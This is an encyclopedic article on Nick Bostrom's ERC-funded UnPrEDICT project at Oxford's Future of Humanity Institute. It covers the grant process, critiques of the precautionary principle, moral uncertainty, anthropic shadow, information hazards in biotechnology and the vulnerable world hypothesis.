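# UnPrEDICT: Nick Bostrom's European Research Council grant at Oxford, 2015–2021

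## The award in 2015

UnPrEDICT was a research project on how to make decisions about catastrophes that are speculative but could be enormous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom led it from 2015 to 2021 at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at the University of Oxford. The European Research Council (ERC), the European Union body that pays for research proposed by individual scientists and scholars, funded it with about €2 million. The project's stated goal in CORDIS, the European Commission's public database of the research projects it funds, is to "supplement or replace the precautionary principle", a family of rules that call for protective action against serious threats before the science is settled. Bostrom's team meant to find better guidance by working through three cases: geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate), biotechnology that could be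 used for both medicine and weapons, and automation and machine intelligence.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom founded FHI in 2005. He was studying "existential risks" as early as 2001, and by about then held a postdoctoral fellowship in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, according to *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a history in the magazine Asterisk. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. By this definition, a collapse from which civilization never recovered would count even if people lived through it, but a war that killed a billion people would not count if the survivors eventually rebuilt.

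The institute owed its start to James Martin, an IT entrepreneur and futurist whom Bostrom met in the early 2000s. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that Martin supplied the first funding through what is now the Oxford Martin School, and that the university initially set FHI up for only three years. Sandberg worked at FHI for most of its life and warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete. FHI belonged to both that school and the Faculty of Philosophy, according to *Future of Humanity Institute* on LessWrong, a web forum that grew partly out of a blog FHI started in 2006. The school stopped funding FHI directly in 2012, according to the Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute*, and other donors kept the institute going.

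The Future of Humanity Institute's first web page, put up while the full site was still under construction, announced four research programmes. Two dealt with improving human capacities, one with the effects of future technologies, and one with global catastrophic risks. The programme on catastrophic risks included the question of what methodological tools such risks require, which is close to what Bostrom asked the ERC to fund a decade later.

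FHI's first major project, ENHANCE, was also EU-funded. It studied the ethics and social effects of human enhancement and ran from 2006 to 2008. The coordinator was in Bristol, and FHI and Oxford's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics handled the part on cognitive enhancement. The CORDIS record lists three other strands, on mood, sporting performance and longer life. It also shows that the Commission had already set the topic, research to enhance human mental and physical capacities, in its work programme.

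This arrangement was awkward for FHI. The institute had only three salaried researchers besides its director in those years, and Sandberg writes that staff sometimes had to work on less relevant topics to pay the bills. On ENHANCE they tried to produce the promised "deliverables" while protecting time for the questions they cared about. According to Sandberg, academic funders like research with high prestige, a track record, a clear target and an obvious disciplinary home, and FHI began with none of these. By 2014 it had a track record. Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković had edited the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of machines that far outperform people, had become a bestseller.

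### How an Advanced Grant works

The European Research Council (ERC), which dates from 2007, suits a group like that better than a topic-driven programme does, because applicants propose their own research questions. Its *ERC in a nutshell* (2014) describes a funder that has no thematic priorities or geographical quotas and selects on excellence alone. The ERC had over €13 billion to spend between 2014 and 2020, about 17% of the budget of Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for those years. Applicants can come from any country, but their host institution must be in the EU (as Oxford then was) or in a country associated with the programme.

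Grant size depends on the career stage of the principal investigator, the person who leads the project. Starting and Consolidator Grants are for people within a set number of years of their doctorate. The Advanced Grant has no such limit and is for established research leaders. In a draft of its 2014 work programme, released shortly before formal adoption, the European Research Council (2013) said applicants were unlikely to succeed without a record of significant achievement over the previous ten years. The usual benchmark was ten senior-author publications in leading journals or three major monographs, at least one of them translated. Panels could also consider other evidence, including prizes, patents and, in fields where it was relevant, three research expeditions.

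An application had four main parts: a five-page synopsis, a two-page CV, a two-page track record and a fifteen-page scientific proposal. The applicant also chose one of 25 panels of senior academics to judge it. Judging then went in two steps, and the practical detail comes from BOKU's *ERC Advanced Grant 2014* (2014), a guide for applicants that a Vienna university circulated:

- In the first step, at least three panel members read the synopsis, CV and track record closely. They read as generalists, and many of their colleagues on the panel might see only the abstract. Fewer than 30% of Advanced Grant proposals had recently survived this stage.
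- In the second step, the panel members got the full proposal and at least three outside specialists reviewed it as well. Starting and Consolidator applicants could be called to Brussels for an interview. Advanced Grant applicants had no interview, so everything depended on the written case.

The panel ranked what was left, and the ERC funded proposals in that order for as long as the money lasted.

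Formally, the university receives the grant, not the professor. Under the European Research Council's draft rules, the university must let the principal investigator direct the research, manage the funds and publish independently, and the investigator can ask to move the grant to another institution. The EU reimburses up to 100% of approved direct costs, such as salaries, and adds a flat 25% of those costs for overheads. The ceiling for an Advanced Grant was €2.5 million over five years, with up to €1 million more for people moving to Europe or buying major equipment.

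In return, the investigator had to spend at least 30% of their working time on the project, compared with 50% for the two junior grants. The lower minimum mattered for Bostrom because it left him time to keep running an institute. It also meant that he could meet the requirement for a five-year Advanced Grant with the equivalent of a year and a half of full-time work, and that other people would do most of the work.

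### The 2014 competition

Bostrom applied in a round that drew 2,287 proposals. The ERC funded 190 of them, or 8.3%, down from 12.3% in the previous round, according to Times Higher Education's *Female success rate dips to 10 per cent in latest ERC grant* (2015). The winners shared €445 million, compared with more than €660 million shared by 284 researchers in 2013. Researchers based in the UK won 45 of the awards, more than those in any other country.

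Part of the drop had an administrative cause. The EU signed the Horizon 2020 legislation only at the end of 2013, which pushed the judging of the Advanced Grant call into early 2015. The ERC explained in its annual report for 2014 that this left less time for evaluation and so led to fewer awards.

The success rate was lowest in the social sciences and humanities, Bostrom's part of the competition. The ERC funded 34 of 525 proposals there, or 6.5%, according to Research Professional News' *8 per cent success rate for ERC advanced grants* (2015).

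The European Research Council's *ERC Advanced Grants 2014 results* (2015), dated 3 June 2015, lists Bostrom under panel SH3, whose field the Council's *ERC Advanced Grant Panel 2014* (2015) gives as "Environment, space and population". This is slightly surprising, because the draft work programme places philosophy under SH5, with literature and the arts, while SH3 covers sustainability science, demography, geography, regional studies and planning. Two philosophers, Nancy Cartwright and Seumas Miller, won grants through SH5 that year. The other two SH3 winners were Serge Hoogendoorn, for a theory of pedestrian and bicycle traffic, and Matthijs Kalmijn, for a study of family complexity.

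Proposals normally went to the panel the applicant preferred, though two panel chairs could agree to move one. These rules suggest that Bostrom probably chose SH3. If so, the first reviewers he had to persuade were mostly not philosophers, and a pitch about how society should handle risky technology may have appealed to them more than one about moral theory. The ERC sent its evaluation reports to the applicants, and there is no public record of what the panel thought of his proposal.

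### The grant and its announcement

The grant agreement was number 669751, under the call ERC-2014-ADG. The EU covered the full sum of €2,066,976, and Oxford was the only participant. The project was planned to run from 1 October 2015 to 30 September 2020, but it finished somewhat later. The exact sum and planned dates come from Fabio Disconzi's *UnPrEDICT*, a privately run web page that reproduces the EU's open data. There is no particular reason to doubt them, since the dates make exactly five years, the normal maximum, and the sum agrees with the round €2 million that Oxford announced.

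€2,066,976 is a little below the average for the round, which works out at about €2.34 million, and some €430,000 under the ceiling. It also includes overheads. If the 25% rate applied to all the direct costs, the sum splits like this:

direct costs = €2,066,976 ÷ 1.25 ≈ €1,653,600

overheads ≈ €413,400

That leaves roughly €330,000 a year for salaries, travel, workshops and other research costs. The split is an estimate because the ERC pays no overhead on some costs, such as subcontracting. The total was a maximum, and under the ERC's rules the final payment depended on what the university spent.

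The ERC published the results of the round on 30 June 2015. The Oxford Martin School announced the grant on 25 August in *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015). It reported that Bostrom had won the grant to improve "the way humanity prepares for speculative but potentially catastrophic threats", and that the team wanted a better alternative to the precautionary principle.

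In the announcement, Bostrom said some people had claimed that technologies such as geoengineering, biotechnology or machine intelligence could do catastrophic harm to civilization or the biosphere, and had concluded that precaution was needed until the science was clearer. But Bostrom said it was "unclear how to apply the precautionary principle" when the research needed to clarify the science might itself cause a catastrophe. Bostrom added that the principle did not account for moral uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about which ethical view is right.

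Little of the quotation was written for the announcement. Its first part matches the project summary on CORDIS almost word for word, and the rest is a close paraphrase. As examples of research that could be dangerous in itself, the summary gives geoengineering experiments and gain-of-function research (laboratory work that gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily). The announcement mentions only geoengineering. The summary's ethical questions include obligations to future generations, discount rates (how much less a future benefit counts than a present one) and the intrinsic value of nature. The announcement mentions only obligations to future generations. It is therefore good evidence of what Bostrom had promised the ERC, but gives very little detail about how the team would do the work.

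### Two titles

The project's name differs by one word between sources. The Oxford Martin School called it "Uncertainty and Precaution—Ethical Decisions Involving Catastrophic Threats", and Oxford's job notice for the project also used "Ethical". The European Research Council's list of winners has "Environmental" instead, as does CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4*, which covers the project's last year.

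The ERC's list predates Oxford's announcement by almost twelve weeks, so European officials cannot have introduced "Environmental" after Oxford publicized the grant. Neither Bostrom, Oxford nor the ERC is known to have publicly explained the difference. The acronym fits both titles, since both words begin with E. It helps to search for the project under both titles. Readers can be fairly sure that they refer to the same grant, because the acronym, the investigator and the three case studies in Oxford's announcement all match the European records from 2015.

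## The research plan: replacing the precautionary principle

Bostrom had promised the ERC something better than the precautionary principle, which has no single agreed wording. A well-known weak form comes from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit. They agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. A government could still decline to act because of the expense.

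The Wingspread Statement, which scientists, lawyers and activists drew up in Wisconsin in 1998, is stronger. Its signatories called for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect. They also put the burden of proof on those who want to carry out the activity. A strict reading would keep a new technology out of use until its developers had shown that it was safe.

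### Two objections

In the project summary on CORDIS, Bostrom objects that if precaution means waiting until the science is clear, the precautionary principle also seems to forbid the dangerous research needed to make it clear. Gain-of-function work is the clearest example. A virologist who wants to know whether a bird flu virus could evolve to spread between mammals can try to breed a strain that does, but that strain might escape. In geoengineering, a small release of reflective particles would teach scientists little about how the monsoons would respond, and a release large enough to teach them would already be changing the climate.

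The other objection, about moral uncertainty, rests on Bostrom's claim that many decisions depend more on ethical parameters than on unresolved scientific questions. Discount rates show how this could be true. A trillion dollars of damage 200 years from now counts as about $137 billion today at a discount rate of 1% a year, but only about $390 million at 4%. Part of that rate reflects how rich future people will be, which is a factual question, but the rest is a judgment about how much their welfare should count, which climate models can't settle.

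### What defenders of the principle can answer

Philosophers such as Stephen Gardiner and Daniel Steel defend a more careful version of the principle. They treat it as a decision rule that requires specifying a harm, a standard of evidence and a remedy. If the harm is bad enough and the evidence for it meets the standard, the decision-maker should adopt the remedy.

The precautionary principle is meant for cases where cost–benefit analysis doesn't work. Analysts normally multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. But suppose scientists can say only that a $10 trillion disaster has a probability somewhere between 0.001% and 10%. The expected loss is then anything from $100 million to $1 trillion, and the analyst has to pick a figure that the evidence doesn't support or leave the disaster out. Defenders of the principle would plan for the upper end of the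 range, as long as there were scientific grounds for taking it seriously.

Gardiner further limits the rule to cases where decision-makers have no reliable probabilities and care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, where the other options could have unacceptable results, and where the feared outcomes are realistic.

The objection about dangerous research is weaker than it first looks against this version, because Steel requires that a precaution not be worse than the harm it is supposed to prevent. An experiment that could start a pandemic would fail that test, and the rule would let a regulator choose a different remedy, such as better disease surveillance.

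But this answer fails when every option carries a risk of catastrophe. Banning the experiment might leave the world unprepared for a natural pandemic, and giving up on geoengineering might leave no quick way to cool the planet. Choosing then requires comparing the risks, and the rule gives little help with that. The evidence standard is also a problem for the risks that interested Bostrom. Defenders set a minimum of plausibility so that people don't take precautions against every imaginable disaster. A risk just above that minimum can justify drastic measures if it is large enough, while one below it is ignored. The response to a speculative danger, such as one from machine intelligence, therefore depends almost entirely on where the minimum is set.

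The objection about moral uncertainty is stronger. Defenders can fairly reply that the rule leaves open what counts as a catastrophe, so people can argue about ethics before they apply it. There may also be less to argue about than Bostrom suggests. Haller's *A Prudential Argument for Precaution under Uncertainty and High Risk* offers self-interested reasons for precaution to people who aren't moved by ethical arguments. If selfish and ethical reasoning both favour avoiding a disaster, a regulator need not choose between them. This works for disasters that would hurt the people now deciding, but much less well for harm that arrives in 300 years or for the loss of a species that nobody uses. In those cases, the rule gives no guidance to people who still disagree about the ethics after debating it.

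### Moral uncertainty as a parliament

Bostrom planned the work in three parts. The first was to combine voting theory with existing research on moral uncertainty, and to find the ethical parameters that make the largest practical difference. Advisers already cope with uncertainty about facts. As the Uehiro Centre's *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty* (2012) points out, they can give useful advice on carbon emissions without knowing exactly how much the planet will warm. Bostrom hoped to do something similar for uncertainty about right and wrong.

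Moral theories are hard to weigh against each other. In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) gave the example of an act that adds 5 units to total happiness but lowers average happiness by 2. Somebody who is unsure whether the total or the average matters can't just weigh the 5 against the 2, because the two theories have no common unit. Many other moral theories reject this kind of adding up entirely.

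Bostrom suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the probability you give it. He had worked on the idea with his FHI colleague Toby Ord. The delegates bargain, trade support across issues and vote, and you do what they decide. They believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so even a small party is worth bargaining with, but in fact the option with the most votes always wins. In Bostrom's example, a person who is 90% confident in egoism and 10% confident in total utilitarianism might give some income to research on existential risk and otherwise live selfishly. Bostrom called the model a metaphor and did not think it was exactly correct.

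Newberry and Ord published the fuller account twelve years later, in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021). They acknowledge the ERC grant by number on the first page, so the grant helped pay for this work. They also date Bostrom's idea to 2006, well before the application.

Newberry and Ord compare the parliament with rival approaches using the example of Kira, who is choosing dinner. Kira has 40% credence in a view on which only human welfare matters, 30% in one that also counts vertebrates such as pigs, 10% in one that counts clams too, and 20% in one that absolutely forbids eating pork.

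- If Kira follows the theory she finds most likely, she orders pork pie, although she is 60% sure that this is wrong. The method also depends on how one counts theories. Someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism, split evenly among ten versions, would have to follow a rival theory with 10%.
- If she picks the option most likely to be permissible, she orders linguine with clams, at 50%. This ignores how much is at stake on each view.
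- If she maximises "expected choice-worthiness", she scores each option on each theory, weights the scores by her credences and adds them up. She probably orders lentil curry, which no view condemns strongly.

Newberry and Ord think the parliament would also choose the curry. The difference from expected choice-worthiness shows up more clearly with a risky experiment. Take an invented case in which a government adviser has 60% credence in a view that gives weight only to people alive today, and 40% in one that gives equal weight to all future generations. The experiment could speed up a vaccine but carries a small risk of a pandemic that ends civilization. Each view has its own scale, from 0 for its worst option to 100 for its best:

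| Option | Present people (60%) | All generations (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Run the experiment now | 100 | 0 |
| Ban it | 0 | 100 |
| Run a safer version later | 80 | 85 |

Under ordinary majority rule, the 60 delegates for present people would run the experiment now and have no reason to bargain. If they believe a lottery will decide the vote, they expect a 60% chance of getting their way, worth 60 on their scale. The other side expects 40 on its own scale. The safer version is worth 80 to the first side and 85 to the second. Both sides therefore gain by agreeing to vote for it, provided they keep their word, and neither has to compare its scale with the other's.

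With expected choice-worthiness, the adviser does have to compare them. If the points are equal, the safer version wins with 82, against 60 for running the experiment now and 40 for a ban. But someone who counts future generations could say that extinction is a thousand times worse than the present-people scale allows for. Multiplying that column by 1,000 makes the ban win, with 40,000 against about 34,000 for the safer version. The ban would still win if the adviser's credence in that view were only 1%. Critics call this fanaticism, because an unlikely theory can determine the choice if the stakes are enormous under that theory. Others would say that the stakes really are enormous, and that it is a mistake to cap their influence.

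The parliament also has a flaw, because its lottery protects a minority only where a compromise is available. Suppose the delegates for present people valued the safer version at only 50. They would refuse the deal, and the experiment would go ahead on a vote of 60 to 40. The minority would have had no chance of a ban, though it bargained in the belief that its chance was 40%.

Newberry and Ord raise a different problem, from voting theory. With three equally likely theories, two thirds of the delegates can prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. A person who makes decisions one at a time could then end up with a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than some other series. A single vote on all of life's decisions would avoid this, but nobody could work out the result. The details of the bargaining are also unsettled. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach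 to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), by Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt, describes the parliamentary approach as so underspecified that its behaviour is largely indeterminate.

The moral parliament represents one person's doubts, but the decisions in Bostrom's ERC proposal belong to governments, whose citizens confidently hold different moral views. A method for handling one person's doubts may help with disagreement among citizens, but it needs an extra argument about whose credences count.

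### Uncertainty about facts

Even a moral parliament that worked perfectly would need estimates of risk before it could vote. In the second part of the plan, Bostrom proposed to combine the ethical work with methods for handling three sources of factual ignorance: information hazards, model uncertainty and anthropic shadow.

An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information, such as the genetic changes that would make a virus more contagious. More information is normally harmless to a person deciding alone, because they can ignore it, but it can cause harm once other people can read it. Information hazards also make risks harder to assess, because experts who know of a danger may have good reason not to describe it. The topic became a substantial part of the project, and CORDIS's *Uncertainty and Precaution* lists "Information Hazards in Biotechnology" among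 the grant's publications.

Model uncertainty is the possibility that a risk estimate rests on a bad theory or a plain error. FHI researchers had already studied it, using the Large Hadron Collider as a test case. Suppose physicists calculate a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that their reasoning is flawed, and the chance of disaster would be 1 in 100 if it were. Then:

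total risk = (0.999 × 0.000001) + (0.001 × 0.01) ≈ 0.000011

This is eleven times the calculated risk, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw. The 1 in 100 is the weak point, because people who don't know what the flaw is can only guess how bad things would be. Doubt about the model can also lower an estimate. If a model predicts a 20% chance of disaster, but there is an even chance that the model is worthless and the real figure is 1%, the combined risk is 10.5%. Model uncertainty is therefore not a general argument for more caution, and it matters most when somebody claims that a risk is tiny.

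### Anthropic shadow

The third source of ignorance is the most disputed. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argued that people underestimate catastrophes that would have left no observers, because nobody can find such an event in their own past. Ćirković had already published the basic model in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), after a stay at FHI.

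The model has a single possible catastrophe, such as a supervolcanic eruption. It happens with probability P, and if it happens, humanity survives with probability Q. By Bayes's rule, the probability that survivors find the catastrophe in their past is:

PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

Suppose the probability of an eruption, P, is 0.5 and the probability that people survive one, Q, is 0.1. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 have no eruption, and people survive on 50 of the 500 that do. Observers therefore exist on 550 planets, and on 50 of those, or about 9%, they find an eruption in their past. The true probability is 50%, which is 5.5 times higher. This ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so Ćirković and colleagues concluded that the historical record should give no confidence about events that nobody could survive.

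Ćirković and colleagues applied this to physics experiments. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees had argued that particle colliders were safe because cosmic rays had struck the Earth and Moon at higher energies for billions of years without destroying them. Ćirković and colleagues replied that nobody would be here to notice if the rays had done so. They thought evidence from elsewhere could help, and cited a calculation, based on when planets form, that put the rate of one type of disaster in the Milky Way at less than one in a billion per year.

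Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. The 9% is what survivors would find if the true probability were 50%, but a geologist knows the record and has to infer the probability from it. Life's long survival is also evidence that deadly eruptions are rare.

A longer record shows why the two effects cancel. Suppose there have been n periods with k eruptions, each period has an eruption with probability p, and life survives each eruption with probability q. The probability of getting that record, with life still going at the end, is:

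(number of ways to arrange k eruptions in n periods) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × qᵏ

The survival term, qᵏ, does not contain p, so it makes every record with k eruptions less likely by the same factor, whatever the true rate. It therefore can't make a high rate look more likely than a low one, and the best estimate of p is still k ÷ n, as with an ordinary coin. With one eruption in 11 periods, for example, a true rate of 1 in 11 makes the record about 72 times likelier than a true rate of 1 in 2. Ćirković and colleagues had written the same expression, with different letters, when they extended their model to several disasters.

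Thomas also imagines a Martian who faces no danger from eruptions on Earth and studies the same geological record. Unlike the human, the Martian could have discovered that life on Earth had ended. But the two have the same evidence about eruptions, so Thomas argues that they should reach the same estimate.

A reply could best start from the question of how people should reason about their own place in the world. Eruptions affect how many observers ever exist, and on some theories merely being a particular observer is evidence for histories with fewer people. Someone who holds such a theory might not treat eruptions like coin flips. Thomas thinks that ordinary reasoning about chance should not depend on this, but expects the point to be controversial. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom do not appear to have published a reply.

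At least for the toy model, Thomas's argument looks right to the extent that one accepts ordinary reasoning about chance, and a regulator should not multiply a historical estimate by 5.5. The argument came out three years after the grant ended, so Bostrom could not have considered it in the proposal.

### From theory to practical rules

The last part of the plan was to derive "mid-level principles and procedures" by working through geoengineering, dual-use biotechnology, and automation and machine intelligence. A mid-level principle is more specific than a moral theory but covers more than one decision. In biotechnology, for example, such a principle might require an outside panel to review any experiment likely to make a virus more contagious, both before the work begins and before anyone publishes the methods.

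Bostrom doesn't explain in his public summary why he chose these three cases, but they test different parts of the framework. Geoengineering involves serious risks whether or not people go ahead with it, and it raises disputes about future generations and the value of nature. Information hazards are most obvious in biotechnology. Advanced machine intelligence had no historical record of catastrophes, so researchers had to rely heavily on models and argument to estimate its dangers. The team later replaced geoengineering with information hazards as a case study, according to CORDIS.

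The summary includes no test of whether the team's guidance was better than the precautionary principle. A reasonable test would have been to give the same hard case to two groups of regulators, one using the new principles and the other using a careful version of the old one, and compare their decisions and reasons.

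## Hires and research, 2015–2021

In December 2015, two months after the grant began, FHI advertised for a researcher to help produce this guidance. Conn (2015) published the notice in *The Future of Humanity Institute Is Hiring!* on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. The job was a Research Fellowship on the "ERC UnPrEDICT Programme" (vacancy 121313), with applications due by noon on 6 January 2016.

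FHI wanted the fellow to be "a strong generalist" who would develop procedures for making decisions about existential risk when the facts are unclear, especially when the main doubt is about the model itself. It also expected the fellow to engage with research on specific dangers, possibly by building a framework for judging uncertain risks from nuclear weapons, climate change, biotechnology or AI. Candidates had to be able to combine work in philosophy, mathematics or economics. These duties match the factual half of Bostrom's plan fairly closely, but FHI mentioned ethics only as something the candidate should know about.

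The other three jobs in the notice were at FHI's Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre, and covered technical AI safety, AI policy and AI strategy. That centre had its own funding. The *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* records that the Future of Life Institute awarded Bostrom $1.5 million in July 2015 to support the centre.

### Who worked on the project

No public record shows who took the UnPrEDICT job, or whether anyone did. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* names the year's new researchers, and most of them clearly came for something else. Jan Leike and Miles Brundage joined the AI centre, as the Future of Humanity Institute (2016) had announced that summer. William MacAskill and Hilary Greaves came to set up an institute for effective altruism. Piers Millett, who had run the support unit for the UN's Biological Weapons Convention, was FHI's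 first specialist in biotechnology policy, and Open Philanthropy funded his work with a separate grant. FHI may have moved an existing employee into the job instead.

Anders Sandberg's role is the best documented. Quartz's *Anders Sandberg*, an undated biography, calls him a senior research fellow on the UnPrEDICT programme and on FHI's collaboration with the insurer Amlin. The University of Oxford's *Dr Anders Sandberg* also lists the project among those he worked on. He was not a new hire, since the University of Oxford's *Anders Sandberg* dates his FHI fellowship from 2007. Given his title, the grant probably paid part of his salary, but how much is unknown.

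Toby Ord probably received some of the money too. Times Higher Education's *Focus on existential threats, philosopher tells researchers* (2020) quotes Ord as saying that the ERC and a philanthropist had allowed him "years of uninterrupted work". He does not name the grant there, but he acknowledged UnPrEDICT's grant number in two papers. According to CORDIS, the project would also contribute to *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk.

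Other researchers' only known link to the project is their work. CORDIS names Owen Cotton-Barratt and Eric Drexler in its account of the project, but neither is known to have held an UnPrEDICT post. *Eric Drexler*, a profile on an effective altruism website, gives his title as Senior Research Fellow for the Alexander Tamas Initiative, a separate AI programme. Ben Levinstein wrote two of the listed papers, and his *Curriculum Vitæ* describes him as a James Martin Research Fellow at FHI in 2015–2016. That title doesn't rule out ERC money, because Sandberg also held it.

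### Moral uncertainty

CORDIS lists 14 publications, dated 2017 to 2020. Its account of the work assigns some of them to the three "work packages", the numbered parts of the research plan, and readers have to place the rest by subject. The account nominally covers April 2020 to March 2021, but the text is older, which makes it a poor guide to the project's last year. It describes *The Precipice*, published in March 2020, as a future book and calls a 2019 article "forthcoming".

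Only two of the 14 belong to the work package on moral uncertainty. In one of them, *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2016), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn look for policies that people with different values could support if machines came to far outperform humans. (CORDIS lists the paper under its earlier title, "Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI".) They ask how the arrival of such machines should change each person's existing position, without trying to settle which values are right.

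Their main example is economic equality. Someone who now gives equality a weight of X should, in special circumstances, give it a weight of f(X), where f might just add something to X. Suppose a libertarian scores equality at 2 out of 10 and a socialist scores it at 7. If AI makes society so rich that helping everyone costs very little, perhaps both scores should rise by 1. The two would still disagree, but they would have moved in the same direction. Bostrom and colleagues call this a "vector field", after the mathematical object that assigns an arrow to every point in a space.

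The method works only if the arrows form a pattern. The authors concede that if advanced AI had a different implication for every ideology, f would be just a lookup table. They think there are patterns, and they group the resulting aims under efficiency, allocation, population and process. One aim is to avoid a race in which developers neglect safety, since nearly everybody loses if the race ends in disaster.

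The vector field is easier to use with real governments than the moral parliament, because nobody has to assign a probability to utilitarianism. But it only indicates the direction in which policy should change, so the libertarian and the socialist could agree that AI makes caution more important and still disagree about whether to allow a particular experiment.

The other paper, by Sandberg and Joao Fabiano (2017), describes a simulation of "moral enhancement", meaning technology that changes people's moral dispositions. The agents play games with one another and can change how much they care about other players' results. Sandberg and Fabiano found that a fairly cooperative society was usually stable if agents with very low payoffs dropped out. But when each agent adjusted its values to become more satisfied, everyone could end up less satisfied. The paper is about how values change, which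 is a different question from how to act when unsure which values are right.

### The natural extinction rate

In the work package on factual uncertainty, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall (2019) estimated how likely humanity is to die out in any one year from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. They based the estimate on *Homo sapiens* having survived for about 200,000 years.

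Suppose the yearly risk were 1 in 14,000. The chance of surviving 200,000 years in a row would be:

(1 − 1/14,000)^200,000 ≈ e^(−14.3) ≈ 0.0000006

At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving this long is about 1 in 1.6 million, and any higher risk makes it even smaller. A yearly risk above 1 in 14,000 is almost impossible to reconcile with the record. At 1 in 87,000, the chance of surviving this long is about 10%, so a risk somewhat above that would be surprising but possible. These figures give the probability of the record for a given risk. Working out how probable a given risk is from the record also requires a starting opinion about the risk, but an ordinary one leads to much the same conclusion.

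Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall considered whether anthropic shadow, a form of survivorship bias, affected their bounds and thought it unlikely. One reason to agree is that a species like ours would last only 14,000 years on average if its annual extinction risk were 1 in 14,000. Most beings who asked about their extinction risk would then belong to young species, unless it takes a species nearly 200,000 years to become able to ask.

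Even the weak bound puts the risk of natural extinction below about 0.7% per century. Sandberg considers the result a strong case that human-made risks are higher. But the calculation limits only the natural risk, so the comparison also requires an estimate of the human-made risk. The method can't provide one for the technologies Bostrom had proposed to study, because humanity has no 200,000-year record with nuclear weapons or engineered viruses.

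Levinstein's two papers fit the plan more loosely. In *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (2017), Levinstein argues that the right rule for scoring the accuracy of a person's probabilities depends on the decisions the person expects to face. For example, a regulator who bans experiments above a risk of 1 in 1,000 needs to be accurate near that figure but can tolerate bigger mistakes elsewhere.

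*Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Levinstein and Nate Soares, is about a traveller trying to avoid Death, who predicts which city the traveller will choose and waits there. Levinstein and Soares argue that people should choose as if their choice also determined what a good predictor expects of them. The traveller should therefore not pay to flee, because Death would have predicted it and be waiting in the other city. The paper is interesting as decision theory, but it is hard to see how a regulator would use it.

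### Information hazards in place of geoengineering

An April 2020 copy of the CORDIS record, on Fabio Disconzi's website, still lists Bostrom's three original case studies. The CORDIS account of the project's work lists information hazards instead of geoengineering, and no public explanation for the change is known.

The change narrowed the project. Information hazards were already in the plan as a source of factual uncertainty, and the team studied them mainly in biotechnology, which was already a case study. Geoengineering would have forced the team to deal with discount rates and the value of nature, two of the ethical questions in Bostrom's application. None of the 14 titles mentions geoengineering or climate, although the project's official title includes "Environmental Decisions".

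The team's work on information hazards is among its most practical. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018), Gregory Lewis, Millett, Sandberg, Snyder-Beattie and Gigi Gronvall argue that security rules in biology concentrate on dangerous materials, when the greater concern is increasingly that of dangerous knowledge, which can spread through published methods even if the materials are locked away.

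One of their examples is a 2001 paper in which Australian scientists reported that a modified mousepox virus had killed even vaccinated mice. The scientists had not been looking for a weapon, and the experiment was over before anyone could debate publication. Another example is a seemingly new botulinum toxin, whose discoverers withheld its genetic sequence in 2013 because they knew of no antidote. An existing antitoxin later proved effective, but the secrecy had made it harder for other laboratories to check whether it worked.

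Lewis and colleagues recommend that scientists look for such hazards before starting an experiment, estimate how much the results would help well-meaning and malicious people, and release them in the way that most favours the well-meaning. For instance, a laboratory might tell vaccine makers about a weakness before publishing it. This is close to the "mid-level principle" that Bostrom had promised. The second step is the weak point, because the people who best understand a result are often those who most want to publish it.

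### The vulnerable world

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is the broadest of the grant's papers on catastrophe. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and a large industrial effort, but nobody knew that before physicists investigated them. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one in a kitchen.

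The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless humanity leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably prevent crimes that nearly everyone opposes, the world can't reliably solve its coordination problems, and people have such varied motives that a few would cause mass destruction if they could. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half lasting over a decade.

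Even a rare motive is dangerous when many people can act on it. If a million people could each build such a weapon, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year would be about 63%.

Bostrom doesn't claim to know that there is a black ball in the urn. If there is, he thinks safety might require extremely effective policing and much stronger global governance, since stopping all technological progress would be unrealistic. In the most extreme version of this policing, everybody would wear a device with cameras and microphones so that the authorities could intervene before an attack.

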